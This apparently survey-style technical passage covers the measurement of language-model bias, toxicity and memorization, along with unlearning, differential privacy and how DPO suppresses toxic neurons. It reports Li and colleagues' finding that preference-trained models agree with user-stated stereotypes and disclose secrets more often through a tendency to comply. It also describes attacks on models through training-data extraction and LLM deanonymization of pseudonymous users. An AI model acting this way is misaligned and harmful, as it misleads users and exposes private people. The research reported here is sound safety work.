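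### How much testing each harm needs

To test for bias, an evaluator has to decide how small a gap is worth finding. Suppose the test should detect a real gap 80% of the time (its power) and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs needed per group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 50% and 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 outputs per group. With only 30 per group, the gap would have to be about 34 percentage points.

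One toxic output shows that a model's toxicity rate isn't zero, but an evaluator needs many non-toxic outputs to show that the rate is low. If each output is toxic with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one toxic output in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is 95%. An evaluator who sees no toxic output in 3,000 random samples can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. When Ethos left OPT-1.3B with no toxic replies out of 200, the result ruled out only rates above 1.5% at the same confidence level.

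| Question | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Do the rates differ, if they are 40% and 25%? | About 150 per group |
| Do the rates differ, if they are 50% and 55%? | About 1,560 per group |
| Do the rates differ, if they are 50% and 52.5%? | About 6,260 per group |
| Is the toxicity rate below 1.5%? | 200, none toxic |
| Is the toxicity rate below 0.1%? | 3,000, none toxic |
| Is the toxicity rate below 0.01%? | 30,000, none toxic |

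A rate of 0.1% can still be a problem, since a service that sends a million replies a day would send 1,000 toxic ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can behave safely in a small test and fail over billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to as many as a thousand times more queries. The simple bound in the table assumes that the test prompts resemble those of real users, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for prompts that work.

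A single output can be very strong evidence of memorization. If a model that can't search the web puts Peter W.'s number next to his name, and the prompt contains neither the number nor a strong hint, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that a model might generate a phone number even after a developer has removed it from the training data, because the model has learned the format of phone numbers. But a random guess at ten digits has only a one in ten billion chance of being right.

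Short or predictable text is weaker evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from entries written after training ended. The model was given 50 tokens from each passage and checked for whether it produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so predictability alone could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. When the next 50 tokens had to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, and that text turned out not to be truly new.

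In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without particular passages. They found 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the surviving completions came from near-copies, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that the model could continue. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a newer model and found that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the completed texts.

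One exact reproduction proves a leak if the text is long and hard to guess and the prompt didn't supply it. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the last condition with the instruction "Repeat after me", which makes a model reproduce text it has never seen as reliably as text from its training data. Whether the model leaked a phone number or produced it some other way may matter little to the person whose number appears on screen, but it matters to the developer, because deleting a record won't help if the model can produce the number without it.

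Failed prompts prove much less, because even 3,000 failed samples only show that the chance of extracting the passage with that one prompt is below about 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using another Dan Brown novel that came out after its training as the comparison. Yet 100,000 tries per passage would reliably produce only 12.3% of the book word for word. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of extracting it.

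To prove that a model hasn't memorized a record, a developer has to check the training data. If neither the record nor a near-copy is there, the model can't have memorized it.

### Stereotypes, quotations and unequal abuse

If a chatbot tells a user that women don't know how to drive, we can tell that something is wrong without seeing what it would have said about men. People would normally call this bias, but the stylistic definition fits it better, provided that the score covers demeaning generalisations as well as rudeness. A classifier that detects only hostile language might give a calmly worded stereotype a low score.

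The choice of definition affects the fix. A filter or preference training can make the chatbot less likely to produce the sentence. An edit that only balances probabilities may leave the chatbot just as likely to produce it, as long as it is equally likely to say the same about men. Rauh and colleagues similarly criticize StereoSet, since a model should not produce some stereotypes at all, however probable their opposites are.

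Some bias tests measure how often a model agrees with stereotypes, without comparing how it treats different groups. Li and colleagues gave models 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups and counted how often the models agreed. The rate of agreement rose from below 40% to above 80% after preference training, which the researchers attribute to a growing tendency to agree with users. A model that endorsed every statement would get the worst possible score even though it treated all 24 groups alike.

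A slur quoted in a history lesson raises the opposite problem, because the word is offensive but the output may not be. The stylistic definition still applies, since a reader can judge the lesson by itself, but the score must depend on c, the context. Rauh and colleagues describe a programmer who writes that some experiments have a bug and adds, "They should all be killed." The second sentence sounds violent only without the first. The Perspective API scores a comment without using the surrounding conversation.

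*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same failure when people quote abusive language to object to it. A list of banned words can't fix this, and making a model less likely to produce the word in any context could damage the history lesson too. A better fix is a classifier that processes the whole exchange, or preference training with labels from people who have read it. Quotation marks don't guarantee that language is harmless either, since according to the paper, speakers can use quoted language to disguise what they really mean.

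Suppose 2% of a model's replies about group A are toxic, compared with 0.5% of its replies about group B. Each toxic reply is a stylistic harm, and the difference in rates is a distributional harm, so a full description of the model's harms needs both categories.

A repair that removes 90% of the abuse would lower the rates to 0.2% and 0.05%. The difference would shrink from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15, but group A would still get four times as much abuse. This inequality would also be harder to detect, because the evaluator would need about 8,700 replies per group instead of 860. Removing all the abuse would solve both problems, while equalising the rates at 2% would solve only the distributional one, by making the model more abusive towards group B.

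Equal counts of toxic replies may also not be enough for a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues argue that calling a girl a terrorist may do less harm than calling a Muslim person one. If so, the same words should score differently depending on their target, and a classifier that ignores the target will understate the difference in harm.

### Private facts that are not in the training data

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 an online comment complaining about a nasty intersection where the writer always got stuck "waiting for a hook turn" on their commute. GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre. The researchers also gave models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. When the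 researchers checked whether the models had memorized the comments, they found only a few common links and quotations.

None of the three formulas measures this harm. "Melbourne" is not toxic, and the inference doesn't depend on treating one group worse than another. The comment's memorization score would be about zero, because a model trained without it could make the same inference. The harm is still instance-level, because it depends on a link between the output and a particular person. Counterfactual memorization therefore measures only one kind of instance-level harm.

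Unlearning and private training can't do much here. There may be no training record about the writer to forget, and making the model forget hook turns would damage its knowledge of traffic rules and still leave other clues. Bogen and colleagues describe a related case in which a developer retrains a model without a person's data. If a user then supplies the person's address and other details, the model may still infer something about that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

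The remaining options are to change the text before the model sees it or to make the model refuse. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial anonymization tool to remove every place name it detected, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Models rarely refused to make the inferences. Llama 2 refused none of the requests, Claude refused 2.8%, and Google's PaLM 2 refused 10.7%, some of which probably triggered filters for other sensitive topics. Those models are old, but the threat has grown since. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with internet access that identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours.

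Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, list five kinds of privacy incident, including leaked training data. They classified 1,322 privacy papers from the past decade and found that 92% were about training data or about protecting conversations from direct exposure. Attribute inference, leaks by AI agents and the gathering of scattered public facts together accounted for less than 8%.

The weights also aren't the source when a model repeats a secret that the user has just told it. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,800 prompts in which a user gave the model a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. Models disclosed more after preference training, perhaps because the training made them more inclined to comply. The memorization score is again zero, since the model copies the secret from the prompt and would do the same with any other string.

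Whether revealing a password is a harm depends on who receives it. A user who asks for their own password back may simply want to see it. An AI agent that emails the password to a stranger has clearly leaked it. Mireshghallah and Li use the theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by its sender, subject, recipient and type, and by the conditions under which people shared it. A text classifier given only the output lacks most of these facts.

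The fix in this case belongs in the system around the model. Developers can limit what an agent may read and whom it may contact. They can also add a filter that blocks the exact string, since the secret appears in the conversation. Preference training could teach the model to respect the user's request. Unlearning becomes relevant only if the company later trains a model on the conversation.

A model can also learn a widely published fact about a public figure, such as a president's place of birth, from its training data and repeat it on request. Thousands of pages contain the fact, so removing any one of them would change almost nothing, and each page's memorization score for that fact is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues designed their measure to separate rare details from common knowledge in this way. No repair is necessary, and trying to unlearn the fact would only make the model less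 useful.

But widely repeated information can still be harmful. Mireshghallah and Li cite a security company's finding that a 2024 archive of the web contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page. A key on a thousand pages might have as low a score on each page as the president's birthplace, but its owner would still want it removed. An unlearning method could remove it only if the forget set included every copy. The definition measures how much the model depends on a record, so a person still has to decide whether the information should be there.

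### One output can have all three aspects

Distributional, stylistic and instance-level harms are different aspects of a model's behaviour, and the same output can involve more than one. Rauh and colleagues also say that their categories are not fully independent. Suppose a model recites an abusive forum post that gives a woman's name and address, and produces such posts about women more often than about men. The post is abusive by itself (a stylistic harm), the address comes from a training record (an instance-level harm), and the difference in rates is a bias (a distributional harm).

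If a model recites an abusive post containing a woman's address, a filter for abusive language might block the post, but the address would stay in the weights, and a politely worded question could still elicit it. Unlearning the post could remove the address without changing how the model talks about other women. A fix that only equalised how often the model recites posts about women and men could succeed by making it recite more posts about men.

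## Memorized personal data: how it is stored and what removes it

Whether a developer can remove a memorized address from a model's weights depends on how the model memorized it and what else the same weights do.

### How much training text models reproduce

Outsiders usually can't check how much a model has memorized, because its developer keeps the training data private. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used three open models whose training data are public. They generated 10,000 texts for each kind of prompt and counted those containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data.

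| Prompt | Texts with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

When the model generated text without a prompt, most of its long matches with the training data were boilerplate, such as licences, code and page templates. When prompted with the opening of a training document, it produced that document's real continuation only 1.0–2.2% of the time. Most of the matches came from other documents, so an extraction rate, which counts only the real continuation, would miss them.

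Some developers publish their own figures, which look lower. The audit in *Mimir* (2026), which describes a small model trained on permissible data, found matches of 50 tokens or more in at most 0.015% of the documents from any of its four sources. But it tested only 500 openings per source and divided the number of matches by the total number of documents in that source, so the percentage was bound to be tiny. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that near-copies were about 24 times as common as exact copies in a family of Google models. The report found no personal information in the memorized outputs, so the rate was too low for its test to detect.

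Barmina and colleagues tested only raw models. The further training that produces a chatbot could raise or lower these rates.

A researcher without the full training data can still test a single passage. Cooper and colleagues turn their comparison with similar, unseen text into a statistical test. If c out of N unseen passages are at least as probable under the model as the suspect passage, then

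p = (1 + c) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 unseen passages are at least as probable as the passage being tested, p is 0.5%, which is good evidence of memorization. A high p doesn't rule out memorization, and neither does a prompt that fails to produce the passage. Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractable only if it passes the test and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries.

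### Why models memorize

Repetition is one cause of memorization. In Barmina and colleagues' experiments, the opening of a long match occurred a median of 4 to 149 times in the training data, depending on the model and prompt. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a test on 965 training documents in which the model rarely continued a text word for word. One of the few documents flagged for similarity was a long Estonian medical text that had entered the training data at least five times. But repetition isn't necessary. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occur once in the data, 6.6% of the unprompted texts from one 7-billion-parameter model still had a long match.

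Larger models generally memorize more, though not always by much. In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters memorized less than the others, while those with 4, 12 and 27 billion barely differed.

A third cause is that some records are too rare for any general pattern to predict. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate model has to memorize such records. Suppose a program learns to label photographs from n examples, and one kind of bird appears only once. If that kind makes up about one in n of all photographs, memorizing its label will help the program label others. If it is far rarer, memorizing the label is almost useless. A single example doesn't show which case applies, so the program must memorize both kinds to get the first right.

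Feldman's main result puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the program gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected share of all data made up by a kind that appeared exactly once among the n examples. In Feldman's numerical case, there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. τ₁ is then about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. If there are ten equally common labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time. A program that memorizes none of these single examples therefore loses about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest possible error in this case is about 15%.

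The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites image and language experiments that support the theory, but notes that the theory assumes a particular distribution of data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features.

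The theory concerns labels, though, and a memorized label is useful because it applies to other members of the same group. Peter W.'s phone number doesn't help a model predict anyone else's. In Feldman's terms it is an outlier, and a model memorizes it because the training process can't separate useless rare examples from useful ones, although a person often can. So the theory explains why models memorize phone numbers, but it doesn't show that a model has to memorize them to perform well.

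### Repeated passages and rare ones

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies how memories form and fade in Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and many saved checkpoints. It counts a passage as memorized if the model continues its first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32. It calls this recitation if the passage occurred more than five times in training, and recollection otherwise. Six identical copies of Peter W.'s details would be just enough to count as recitation.

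They break down the effect of each training update on a passage like this:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × cos(angle)

The angle is between the update and the direction that would lower the passage's loss fastest. The update strengthens the memory if the cosine of this angle is positive, weakens it if it is negative, and has no effect on the passage if the cosine is zero.

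In the 1-billion-parameter model, memorized passages benefited most from their own appearances in training. The cosine was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for unmemorized ones. The cosine for the rest of the training data was negative for recited passages, so other text kept overwriting them and they needed new copies to survive. It was close to zero for recollected passages, which lets a rare record survive without new copies.

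Selection probably accounts for part of this difference. The final model wouldn't recite a rare passage that other training had overwritten, so that passage wouldn't be in the recollected group. The result is still a privacy problem, because a developer can't count on further training to erase a phone number that appeared only a few times. Overwriting of recited passages was also weaker in larger models, which helps explain why they memorize more.

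Most of the learning and forgetting took place in the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues then zeroed the weights that had contributed most to the memories. Zeroing at most 0.002% of the weights stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from reciting any of the memorized passages in the sample, and raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough. They suggest that this head is part of a mechanism shared by many memories, so disabling it may block recitation without erasing the text. The sample had only 64 memorized passages, and the edit's effect on other abilities is unknown.

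### Removing memories by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to suppress memorized text without first listing the passages. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. A memorized passage has high curvature in some direction, because a small change in the weights along that direction ruins the model's recitation.

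Each memorized passage is sharp in its own direction, and most other passages are flat there. If 1,000 passages each have a curvature of 100 in a private direction and 1 in a direction that all of them use, then averaging over the passages gives each private direction a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the shared direction still has 1. The directions used for memorization therefore end up among the flattest.

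The method works in five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. For each weight matrix W that the method will edit, record the activations a that enter it and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
2. Average these into two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Together they give an approximation of the average curvature, known as K-FAC, that is small enough to compute.
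3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, which are their natural axes. Each pair of an output axis uᵢ and an input axis vⱼ is one direction in which W can change, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ.
4. Rewrite W in terms of these pairs. The weight on each pair is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, set the other Cᵢⱼ to zero, and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

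Ethos also rotates weights into new axes and zeroes some of the entries, but it ranks the entries by how much fine-tuning changes them, whereas the curvature method ranks them by how widely the model uses them.

Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorized text uses the flat directions. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

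They then edited three later layers and compared the result with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses a forget set and a retain set to learn which individual weights to switch off. They tested both methods on held-out memorized passages from the training data and on famous historical quotations, which were not in the forget set.

| OLMo-2 7B | Memorized passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
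|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed memorized text similar to its forget set but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed both kinds of text, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

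The last row complicates their explanation, because a singular value decomposition of the weights ignores curvature, yet cutting its small components did almost as well on this model. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter version, where 27.7% of quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% for the decomposition. Each method used its own tuned settings and layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

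The edit also damaged other abilities. The model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied. It kept 74–86% on factual questions without a source text and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one example, the edited model reasoned about three flocks of sheep exactly as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, mostly survived, but accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

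This is a serious problem for removing personal data, because a chief executive's name and a private person's phone number are both specific facts that few passages support, and curvature can't be used to tell which is private. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim that their edit fully removes memories, and they expect that further training could bring them back. It is therefore safer to describe the edit as suppression than as removal.

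### Unlearning chosen passages

A developer who knows which passages to remove can target them directly. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) did this in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, using gradient ascent on GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. To decide when to stop, they counted a passage as forgotten once two scores fell to the average for text the model had never seen.

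The first score is the share of the passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given everything before them. For the second, the model continues the passage from every possible cutoff point, and the score is based on how many ten-token runs in its output also occur in the real remainder. Averaging over the cutoff points covers both short and long prompts.

The larger models forgot their target passages with little or no loss of general ability, and sometimes improved. But forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, which Jang and colleagues reduced by unlearning one smaller group at a time. The difficulty of unlearning also depended on the kind of text, such as code or encyclopedia articles. Unlearning may also have side effects on other people's data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) cites evidence that unlearning some records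 can make it easier to tell whether others were in the training set.

All of this assumes that the developer already has the passages, but a person who asks a company to remove their address won't know which documents contain it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call finding the passages forget set curation. They studied it with songs and books, whose text spreads widely. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents of one training collection, and the researchers found the song in a computer program and a sandwich review. Some text also predates the work, as when a recent song quotes a poem from 1910.

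The researchers tried to make six models stop reproducing 50 works each without affecting other works. They built the forget sets either by searching the training data for matching text or by using the exact passages they would later test. The second option isn't realistic, but it shows what perfect knowledge of the target would achieve. The table gives averages for SimNPO, an unlearning method based on preference training.

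| Source of the forget set | Fall in reproducible passages, requested works | Fall in reproducible passages, other works |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data (three versions) | 20.5–21.6% | 23.4–26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

Unlearning based on search results suppressed the requested works only weakly, and suppressed other works slightly more. Unlearning based on the test passages suppressed almost everything, including most of what the models were supposed to keep. The choice of unlearning method mattered as much as the search. On three of the models, with the same set of search results, suppression was 10.5% with SimNPO and 98.2% with UNDIAL, which retrains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. But UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5% of the other works' passages.

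General tests can miss this damage. With the test passages as the forget set, UNDIAL left the average score on six ability tests essentially unchanged, but the model could no longer reproduce 84.1% of the passages from other works that it could reproduce before.

Jha and colleagues didn't test personal data, so their results may not fully apply to it. A phone number is easier to search for than a song, at least if every page writes it in the same format. A company might also be more willing to suppress other people's phone numbers by accident than to lose exact quotations from laws or poems. A useful test for personal data would measure how many copies of a record a search misses and how much harmless text is removed along with the record.

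### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy avoids the search for passages by limiting every record's influence during training. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

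A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the first term's bound fails. For example, S could be all the models that correctly complete "Peter W.'s phone number is". Suppose a model trained without his record has a one in ten billion chance of doing so, the same as a random guess. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding his record can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in ten billion.

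If k records contain the same information, the guarantee weakens quickly. Let D₀ be the dataset with all k records, and remove them one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Each step changes one record, so the definition applies to each step:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S]

The group privacy bound for k records is e^(kε). With ε = 1, that is about 2.7 for one record and about 490 million for twenty. If δ is above zero, it also grows with k, to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

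How much a given factor matters depends on how likely the outcome was without the records. The table compares the phone number with a pattern that a model would have a 10% chance of showing anyway.

| Records with the content (ε = 1) | Factor | Highest chance of the phone number | Highest chance of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in ten billion | 27% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 in ten billion | No limit |
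| 6 | 403 | 4 in 100 million | No limit |
| 20 | 490 million | 4.9% | No limit |
| 24 | 26 billion | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the bound is above 100%. A phone number on six pages still has strong protection here, because a model is very unlikely to guess it. For the pattern, the guarantee sets no limit once three records contain it. A guarantee that hides one person therefore does not constrain a pattern that many records share. This is partly deliberate, because a model has to learn shared patterns to learn grammar.

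### Privately trained models

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training could sample the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Setting δ aside, ε = 2 means that including one sequence can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 7.4. For seven sequences, the limit is 1.2 million.

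These bounds are upper limits, and the model did much better in practice. The developers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked for exact or nearly exact continuations. They detected none, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training had memorized a measurable amount.

Private training made the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for the largest GPT-2. Its developers estimate that it is about five years behind non-private models.

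Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also makes models state more falsehoods. They asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model twice VaultGemma's size, trained on the same data mixture. Private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, so a model that hasn't learned a fact may give a wrong answer instead of leaving the fact out.

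They also measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 15 passes on facts about made-up places, such as a country's capital. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a weak guarantee, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts even at that frequency.

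The group privacy bound for 900 copies is extremely large, yet the model learned none of the copied content, so a loose bound doesn't mean that a model will learn the content. How much it learns depends on the noise and on the amount of other data, and the small GPT-2 experiment may be a poor guide to a model trained on trillions of tokens. But the noise affects private and public facts alike. Training strict enough to prevent a model from learning Peter W.'s phone number will also prevent it from learning many harmless facts that appear on only six pages.

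## Toxic language: how it is represented and what makes a model stop producing it

A model learns to write insults from so many comments, articles and stories that no forget set could list them all, whereas a phone number may come from only six web pages. Researchers have therefore looked for toxicity in the model's activations and studied how training affects it there.

### A direction for toxicity

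A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained one on GPT-2 Medium, using 561,808 online comments with labels for toxicity. They averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens in a comment to get a vector h. A probe of this kind learns a vector w and a constant b such that

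Pr(toxic) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe gives the comment an 88% chance of being toxic if w · h + b is 2, and a 12% chance if it is −2. Moving h along w raises this probability, so w is the toxicity direction. The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, with test accuracies from 91.0% (Mistral-7B) to 96.1% (Gemma-2-2B).

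Accuracy alone is weak evidence. If a tenth of the comments were toxic, a probe that called everything harmless would score 90%, and even a good probe may find information that the model doesn't use when it writes. A better test is to subtract the direction while the model generates text:

h′ = h − αw

This edit subtracts the same amount every time, whereas the gender edit described earlier removed only as much of the gender direction as each activation contained.

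Lee and colleagues tried it on 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.453 to 0.245, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.6. Perplexity can rise much more than this. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues lowered the score from 0.496 to 0.335 with α = 2, but perplexity rose from about 7 to 15. With α = 3, the score was 0.267 and perplexity was 34.

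Representing toxicity as a single direction is also a simplification. Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into its three main directions, which corresponded, in order, to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the model's neurons pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, so a change that reduces one kind of toxicity can increase another.

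### Preference training leaves the toxic neurons in place

Each layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it is active, and a value vector v, which is what it adds to the model's activations. The neurons in a layer together add

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming activation vector. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or zero. Lee and colleagues looked for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as w, and found that they make particular kinds of abusive word more likely. One promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one such vector, which promotes swear words and "garbage", lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

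They then trained the model with DPO, the form of preference training that works directly on pairs of answers. To build 24,576 pairs, they had GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia twice, once normally (the preferred continuation) and once while using the probe to push it towards toxic language. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, by which point its toxicity score had fallen from 0.453 to 0.208. For example, the original model swore when given the word "Holy", while the trained model continued with "cow, this is a great book!"

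The toxic vectors were still there after training. Every set of weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means the same direction). But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in x. If k · x was 3 before training and the shift lowers it by 3, the neuron stops activating even though neither of its own vectors has changed. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic neurons. They suspect the cause is the penalty for drifting from the original model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

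To test this explanation, a small internal adjustment was made so that the bypassed neurons could become active again. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value, with no loss of fluency. So although DPO changes the model's weights, it had suppressed the toxic behaviour without removing the ability to produce it.

### Most of the reduction comes from other neurons

The toxic neurons became less active after DPO, but that doesn't show how much of the drop in toxicity they caused. Yang and colleagues measured this with activation patching, which copies activations from one version of a model into another. They set a chosen group of neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and left everything else alone. If that group were responsible for the whole effect, the patched model would be no more toxic than the DPO-trained one.

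In GPT-2, patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity direction lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. Patching these neurons therefore reproduced about 24% of DPO's reduction.

| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
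| Toxicity direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction from those 256 | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16% |
| All four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

(The paper also gives a DPO score of 0.221 for Mistral-7B, but its percentages fit the 0.191 used here.)

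To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds along the toxicity direction w. They multiplied the neuron's activation m by v · w, where v is its value vector and w is scaled to length 1. After DPO, this contribution fell in 52–58% of neurons and rose in the others. The neurons whose contribution fell form four groups, because a neuron's value vector can point towards or away from toxicity and its activation before DPO can be positive or negative.

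Neurons pointing towards toxicity lowered their contribution by becoming less active. If v · w is 0.5 and the activation falls from 2.0 to 1.8, the contribution falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Neurons pointing away from toxicity lowered theirs by becoming more active. If v · w is −0.5 and the activation rises from −0.10 to −0.06, the contribution falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Such changes are tiny, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons.

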